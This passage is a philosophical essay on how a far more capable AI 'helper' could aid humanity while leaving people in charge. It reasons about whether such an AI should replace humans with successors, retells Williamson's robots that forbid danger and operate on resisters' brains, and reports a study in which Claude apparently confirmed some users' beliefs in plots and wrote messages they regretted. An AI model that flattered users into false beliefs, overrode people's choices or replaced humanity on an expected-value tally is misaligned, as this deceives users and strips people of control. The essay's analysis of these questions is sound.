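Since every theory has serious problems, the helper may be unsure which to follow. It could act on the one it considers most likely. Greaves and Ord object that if there are many theories, the most likely one might have a probability of only 10%. The helper could then choose an option that it was 90% sure was much worse than another. They find it more plausible to weight each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is true and add up the results, as people do with ordinary uncertainty about facts.

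Suppose the helper gives the total view a probability *p* and the narrow person-affecting view the rest. A unit of welfare for a living person counts equally on both. The expected scores are:

- **Survivable transformation:** 1,620*p* + 720(1 − *p*) = 720 + 900*p*
- **Substitution:** 3,920*p* + 320(1 − *p*) = 320 + 3,600*p*

Substitution wins if *p* is above about 15%. If the successors at 90 numbered 400 billion instead of 40 billion, it would win with *p* at little more than 1%. Greaves and Ord show that, quite generally, as the population at stake grows, this method tends to favour whatever the total view or a critical-level view favours, even if the person using it thinks those views are unlikely. They have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the method. If a helper was 98% sure substitution was wrong and went ahead because of the other 2%, its decision would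 be hard to defend to the people it was replacing.

The method also needs a common scale for theories that measure different things. Greaves and Ord compare 4 people with a welfare of 50 each and 16 people with a welfare of 25 each. The total view favours the larger group by 200 and the average view favours the smaller by 25, so if the two views are equally probable, the larger group seems to win. But multiplying every score on the average view by a million would leave that view's rankings unchanged and make the smaller group win overall. Greaves and Ord discuss several ways to fix the scale, and each has problems. Unless people knew how the helper had fixed the scale, they could not rule out that it had chosen one that gave the answer it wanted.

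Substitution, unlike aid, is also irreversible. If humans die out and the helper later decides this was a mistake, it might grow new human bodies from stored genes, but it could not bring back the people or a tradition that anyone had grown up in. If it waits and later finds that substitution is right, it can still go ahead.

To see what waiting might be worth, suppose *p* is 20%, a century of further thought would settle which theory is true, and the delay would lower the total view's score for substitution from 3,920 to 3,800. Substituting now has an expected score of 1,040. Choosing survivable transformation and ruling out substitution scores 900. Choosing survivable transformation and deciding about substitution in a hundred years scores 0.2 × 3,800 + 0.8 × 720 = 1,336.

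This advantage depends on learning something in the meantime. The impossibility results give reason to doubt that a century of philosophy would produce agreement, but the helper might still discover whether artificial minds are conscious, or whether humans and their supposed successors could live on the same planet.

The value of waiting is not a reason to leave humanity alone while the helper thinks, because death can't be undone either. At the present rate, more than six billion people would die in a century of inaction. Aid would save many of them and keep all of the helper's later options open. Transformation is riskier than this example assumes, because it might be fatal, and people whose values had changed might no longer see what was wrong. If the helper were less than 64% confident that people would survive transformation, the narrow person-affecting view would favour aid. A more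 confident helper would still have a reason to start with aid if it expected to learn more about survival before it had to decide.

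## What kind of help leaves people in charge of their future?

A helper that only gave aid might still leave people with nothing to decide. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. Their orders are "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, and they ruin Underhill, who sells simpler robots. They forbid people to do anything dangerous, and they make those who resist happy by operating on their brains. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, tries and fails to stop them. After his own operation he says he is happy too, and Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

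Williamson traced the story's feeling to his early childhood on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico. The place frightened his mother, who kept him in a crib when he needed to get out and crawl. He said he had felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

The humanoids are easy to condemn because, as Yudkowsky points out, they prevent pain and distress but care nothing for liberty or the other things people love. A sincere helper would care about liberty and leave Sledge's brain alone. But if it could do everything Underhill does, and do it better, he might still be left with nothing to do.

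### When a bigger gift leaves more freedom

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two dangers of help from a much stronger agent. The help can be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her, or she can trust it so much that she stops trying. A daughter whose parents put a hundred million dollars in a trust fund for her still has plenty to do but less reason to do it, although some children in her position turn out well.

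A helper could try to keep people making an effort by pretending that it would not rescue them. Yudkowsky objects that people may want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He would also rather change people's circumstances than change people themselves so that they always make an effort.

His main example concerns money. A powerful AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750 this year. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. She seems to have made 99.975% of the money herself. Yet if she had done no work at all, the AI would have given her the whole million. Now suppose that the AI instead gives her a million whatever she does. If she earns *e* dollars, the two kinds of help leave her with:

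- **Floor:** max(*e*, 1,000,000)
- **Flat gift:** *e* + 1,000,000

| She earns | Total with the floor | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 999,750 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,750 |
| 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,200,000 |

With the floor, nothing she earns below a million changes how much she has, whereas with the flat gift every dollar she earns adds to her total. If she earns $999,750, the flat gift is 4,000 times larger than the top-up, yet it constrains her less. Some welfare systems have the same fault as the floor, because they withdraw a dollar of benefit for each dollar a claimant earns.

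The flat gift keeps her work connected to its reward, but she might still lose interest in working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish lottery winners' annual earnings fell by about 1% of their prize. That effect is modest, but a gift that also freed people from illness and old age might have a larger one.

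Floors are not always bad. A floor of $20,000 would leave this woman's efforts untouched and would save someone else from hunger. Hardly anyone wants some things to depend on effort. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. No mother wants her son's life to depend on whether she remembered to hang up the mosquito net. A floor under survival and health takes away little that people want to do for themselves, far less than a floor under careers, friendships and marriages would.

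### Does it matter how the helper reasons?

Suppose one AI gives the woman a million dollars because it gives everyone a million. Another AI's goal is for her to end the year with exactly $1,999,750. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her a million too. The gift and the result are the same in both cases. If she is less free in the second case, the value of help seems to depend on the helper's private reasoning. That sounds odd and makes the helper's job harder, but Yudkowsky accepts it because people sometimes care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

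A reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested a better answer by asking what each AI would have done if she had worked more or less. The one with a general policy would have given her the same million, while the one with a target would have adjusted its gift to cancel out whatever she did. Her choices therefore affect her life more under the first AI, and that matters regardless of what the helper is thinking. People already judge ordinary cases this way. They wouldn't say an assistant had really made a decision if her manager would have overruled any other choice.

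This answer is demanding for a helper that can foresee what people will choose. To leave people free in some matter, it must be willing to act the same way whatever they choose, even when it foresees a bad choice. In practice, how free people are depends on which mistakes the helper will let stand. It could prevent fatal mistakes and still leave people free to take up the wrong career. But if it corrected every mistake, they would have no freedom left.

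The woman can't tell the two AIs apart by looking at the cheque. She could tell them apart more easily if the helper announced a rule in advance and kept to it for everyone.

### Rules instead of favours

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by thinking about courts. He used to think it foolish for judges to follow old decisions, since later judges know more. Then he learned that predictable law lets people sign contracts and make plans. Gravity is predictable too, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes instead of asking for exceptions. If a godlike being granted exceptions, people would spend their time asking for them.

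He therefore suggests that the kindest gift might be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to learn and use. For example, everyone who lives long enough now grows weak and dies, and a helper could change that without managing anyone's life. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He would also like one person to be able to read all of the law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night, a standard that modern law falls well short of.

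Background rules protect people's ability to plan, but they suit some problems better than others. A rule that nobody ages is easy to understand, while a rule that nobody can be murdered would need some way to tell murder from an operation or a boxing match. One reader worried that improved rules would be so complicated that they amounted to a mind, leaving people under an alien intelligence disguised as nature. A helper could avoid much of this problem by using rules for ageing, infection and famine, and leaving conduct to human courts.

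Rules of this kind also apply to everyone, including people who don't want them. When Yudkowsky described his plans for a superintelligence in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson replied that many people would see the attempt to build one as an act of war against them, even if its aims were fair. Yudkowsky answered that dividing a pie equally is different from seizing it. That is true, but people may still object to a stranger dividing it without asking them.

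Yudkowsky himself warned in 2004 that arrangements like these are easier to build into the world than to remove. That counts against having the helper disappear, because people would be stuck with any rule that turned out badly. Before leaving, it should at least give people a way to change what it has done and check that they can use it.

### Help that waits to be asked

A more cautious helper could offer only information. It might publish the recipe for a malaria vaccine and leave people to test it, argue about it and decide whether to make and use it. But information is of little use to a village with no clinic, and some of what the helper knows could help a murderer make a plague. The helper would also have to decide which truths to mention, and it could steer people by its choice. This would be harder if it published the same answers for everyone and let rivals and critics question it.

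A superior intelligence could instead help only when asked. This spares people help they don't want, but they may ask for the wrong thing, like Fred, who wanted the genie to grant a wish that would kill him. They may also ask for so much that they stop making their own decisions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how this happens with a much weaker helper. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used language models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages. They were looking for exchanges that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values.

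Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words, and regretted it at once. One summary of such cases includes the remark "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in plots against them after Claude agreed that the plots were real, and most of these users expressed no regret.

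Users usually sought this kind of help and seldom argued with it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested the sort of model developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. It did not reliably steer Claude away from answers that took decisions out of users' hands.

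These figures mostly measure risk. The researchers saw single conversations and rarely knew what people did next. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and they think the true rate is higher. The AI models that rated the conversations made mistakes, although more than 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Users who rate their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

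A sincere and capable helper wouldn't confirm anyone's delusions, so the worst of these cases tell us little about such a helper. The ratings are more informative because they suggest that immediate satisfaction is a poor sign of whether help has left people in charge. A woman whose helper always wrote the perfect message to her husband would have no cause to complain, but she might gradually lose track of what she wanted to say to him. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of control. Someone who uses satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars and still go where she likes. A helper that waits to be asked could therefore answer questions about routes and doses freely, but respond to a question about a marriage by first asking the woman what she thinks.

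### Living beside people who said yes

Even if transformation is opt-in, people who decline it will have to live in a world changed by those who accept. Suppose nine lawyers in ten accept a change that lets them read a thousand cases in an hour. Nobody forces the tenth to follow, but she will soon have no clients, and her children will grow up among people who find them slow. If she then accepts the change, the helper can say that she agreed to it, but she would have refused if the other lawyers had refused too.

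*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control in a similar way, through a series of useful improvements. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, that dependence would end. Governments might become like those funded by oil, which have less need to listen to the public because they don't rely on its taxes.

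Each step would make sense to whoever took it, since a firm or country that kept humans in charge would lose to one that didn't. People might end up rich but without influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing with modern tools while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In a worse outcome, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Opting out might become impossible, much as it is now hard to deal with a court without a lawyer.

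This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed such a process from beginning to end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair for forecasts but matters less here, because the helper is already far more capable than humans when it arrives.

Even a sincere helper could make people unnecessary, leaving them with nothing to bargain with. People whom it feeds and defends can't go on strike as mistreated factory workers can, so they can only appeal to its kindness. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI profits to pay for human participation. They admit that such measures sacrifice some of AI's benefits, which gives everyone a motive to get round them. They also admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping people from losing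 their influence.

If human surgeons kept operating to preserve humanity's independence, some patients would die whom the helper could have saved. But surgeons can keep their skills without operating on patients. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators even though autopilots do much of the flying. The helper could train surgeons and engineers in the same way, so that people could manage if it left.

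Separate regions would protect people who refuse to change better than a right to say no would. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one way of life to suit them all. His utopia is a framework that lets them found, join and leave different communities. A helper could reserve land and energy for people who wanted to stay as they are and stop their neighbours from buying them out, so the tenth lawyer would have clients there.

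Somebody would still have to draw the borders. If 5% of people refused transformation and received 5% of the land, it is unclear what would happen when another 10% changed their minds. Yudkowsky raises a related worry that letting every individual go their own way from the start would permanently settle how individuals may affect one another, before anyone had learned whether the settlement was good. The refusers would also know that they depended on the helper to guard them, as the isolated peoples of the Amazon depend on Brazil.

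### Who can consent for a species?

People in separate regions can each choose differently, but some kinds of help must reach everyone or no one. Target Malaria is an international research project that hopes to reduce malaria by altering mosquitoes. Mosquitoes can fly to people who haven't agreed to them, so before the project released modified insects in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, in 2019, it sought the agreement of the village as a whole. The country's government stopped the project in August 2025. The decisions to release the insects and to stop the project each overrode some people who disagreed.

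In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), the Swedish philosopher Kalle Grill discusses group decisions that restrict the group's own members. Groups often limit their options to live as they want, as when a town bans cars from its centre. If one objector could block every such measure, he would control how everyone else lives. But if a measure goes ahead despite his objection, it restricts him without his consent. Grill argues that the decision should depend not only on the share of people in favour, but also on how much each person stands to gain or lose and why they agree or refuse. For example, someone may vote for a measure only because she thinks it will be good for others, which is different from wanting it for herself.

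His approach gives a better answer than a simple vote in some cases a helper might face. Suppose 90% of people mildly prefer a world without pain, and 10% would find such a world unbearable. The 90% would win a vote, but the 10% have far more at stake. If the majority wanted pain abolished for the objectors' own good, they would also be acting paternalistically. By contrast, if 10% mildly disliked the altered mosquitoes and the rest were losing children to malaria, the objectors would have a weak case.

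The helper could often avoid the need for a collective decision by offering help that people can decline. Each person could choose whether to take a pill against ageing, whereas a change to everyone's cells would need a decision by the whole species. The pill might be slower and cost more, and some people would die because they distrusted it, but only children would need someone else to consent for them.

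Children can't decide for themselves, and letting their parents decide is also risky. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court should also have asked the children, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Feinberg discussed the case in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) and argued that adults must not close off choices that a child will be entitled to make when she grows up.

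A region of unaltered humans would therefore have to let its children learn about the alternatives and leave. The same principle limits what parents outside the region may do, since a girl they transform at two can't decide at eighteen whether to live as a human being. Yudkowsky suggests that a future society might require a six-year-old to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to be next, and this rule seems right for transformation.

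Medicine is different, because a child who dies of measles can't make any later choices. Courts already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. But a cure for ageing could wait until a child is old enough to choose it, since ageing does little harm during childhood.

### Trying things first

A helper could also introduce changes in small steps and undo those that went wrong. This protects people from errors nobody foresaw. It works well for a drug that wears off in a week, but less well for changes to how a society lives. The British writer David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change but hard to know what is wrong with it. By the time people know, they have built their lives around it. For example, a city with distant suburbs and no trains can't go back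 to walking, even though any one driver can sell her car.

The helper would foresee more than Collingridge's engineers could, but people would have to trust its predictions. They could check them by having volunteers in one region try a change while everyone else waited. Each trial would need to last until the volunteers' children grew up, which would take at least twenty years, so ten steps in a row would take at least two centuries. That pace is reasonable for altering human emotions but far too slow for distributing vaccines, whose effects doctors can measure within months.

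Some philosophers would put off the largest decisions for much longer. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should enter a "Long Reflection", a period of thinking about which future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objected in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that stopping everyone from acting early would require a very powerful authority, and he expected people to become too attached to the status quo.

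The helper could supply that authority, but then it would be guarding people while they thought about their freedom. Because it would be the wisest mind available, people might also ask what it thought, and they would then be learning its views instead of forming their own. The helper could reduce this danger by answering factual questions but withholding its opinion about the ideal future. People could deal with Hanson's other worry by setting a date for each decision, so that nobody could block a proposal by letting a postponement continue.

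Humanity could receive medical aid during a long reflection, since this aid keeps later options open. The people it saved could also take part in the discussion.

### What would be left to do?

Even if the helper chose well among these designs, so that people were healthy, free from coercion and able to make choices that had consequences, they might wonder what to choose once every serious problem was solved. Bostrom takes up this question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). If machines did all paid work, people would be redundant in a fairly shallow way, since they could still spend their time on exercise, learning and raising children. But at a more advanced stage, a pill could keep them fit, a device could put knowledge into their brains, and a robot could look after their children better than they could. They would then have no practical reason to do even these things.

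Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she wants to get it there with a club, and a machine can't do that for her because her own effort is part of the goal. People also kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A quarter of a century later, Chess.com, a website where people play each other, had 100 million members.

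Games are a less satisfactory replacement for science, because a scientist usually wants to find out something that nobody knows. To avoid discouraging research as the Overlords did, a helper could withhold its answers until somebody asked for them. That might be enough for a mathematician who enjoys the search, but it would be wrong to withhold the cure for a disease this way, since patients want the cure and don't care who finds it.

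Other purposes survive because people want things from particular people. A woman may want her brother to sing at her wedding even though a machine could sing better, and her wish gives him a reason to practise. Bostrom includes such ties, along with traditions and promises, among the things that could still give people something to do. They provide a sturdier purpose than golf does, because the brother doesn't have to pretend that the song matters when his sister wants it from him and nobody else can sing it in his place.

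Self-government is similar. If a town has to decide whether to allow transformation within its borders, the helper can predict the results and draft the law. But if the helper also makes the decision, the town has not governed itself, even if it would have decided the same way. The residents still have to meet, listen to each other and vote, which the humanoids never asked Underhill's town to do.
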